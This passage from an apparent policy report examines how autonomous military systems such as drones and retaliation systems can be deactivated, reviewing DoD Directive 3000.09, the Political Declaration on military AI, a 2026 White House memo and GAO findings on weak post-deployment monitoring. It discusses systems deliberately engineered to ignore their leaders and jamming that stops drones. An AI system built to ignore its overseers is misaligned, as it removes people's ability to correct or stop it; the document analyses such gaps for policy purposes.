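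Whether three days is long enough depends on the threat. A missile attack on the leadership is over within an hour or so, and a retaliation system that kept its authority for three days would have ample time to respond, so the limit would weaken deterrence very little. Drones patrolling a strait would be much more vulnerable, because an enemy could jam them for a week, longer than their authority would last. The design also does little to resist coercion, since a neighbour can demand that the government stop sending renewals.

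Halting when contact is lost is the safest default for the owner, but it lets an enemy with a jammer stop the system without stealing any key. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and that most uncrewed systems still need a continuous link to an operator. When jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, most of them crash or drift off course. They fail because they cannot work alone rather than by design, but the military result is much the same. This vulnerability gives armies a strong reason to build drones that can carry on without contact.

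A retaliation system cannot shut down by default when it loses contact, because it has to work when the leadership has gone silent. Other systems can shut down only some functions. A drone that loses contact might stop choosing targets but keep navigating so that it can fly home.

### What military rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department announced a new version in January 2023 (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The directive requires weapons to have clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. It also makes any use of AI subject to the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that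 show unintended behaviour.

The original directive also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets after losing contact, which is a partial version of halting by default. Its list of possible causes of failure, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), included degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, although their speed gives states one of the better reasons to automate a response.

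The international counterpart is the Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in February 2023. Under the text given in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states "should" build in the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The final version, published that November, mentions deactivation only as an example of how a state might respond to such behaviour. MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

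The word "unintended" leaves a gap in both the ethical principle and the declaration, because neither clearly forbids a state from deliberately building a system that ignores its leaders. If a fault causes a system to ignore them, that behaviour is unintended and its owner should be able to deactivate it, but a system that engineers built to ignore them is behaving as intended. A Senate bill whose text the Office of Senator Coons (2026) published in June would turn a similar requirement into law and extend it to illegal behaviour, but it would leave the same gap.

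In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action could include a shutdown, but the memorandum does not specify one. CSIS wants the new directive to cover the software that assigns targets to many weapons at once, as well as the weapons themselves. This would matter for stopping an attack, because operators could deactivate one drone while the software sent another to the same target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest revision.

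Written requirements also depend on someone noticing that a system has gone wrong. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. A 2021 Pentagon memo encourages continuous monitoring of AI systems after deployment, but three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor theirs this way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements did not match the memo's principles, though some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps teach those principles across the department had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February.
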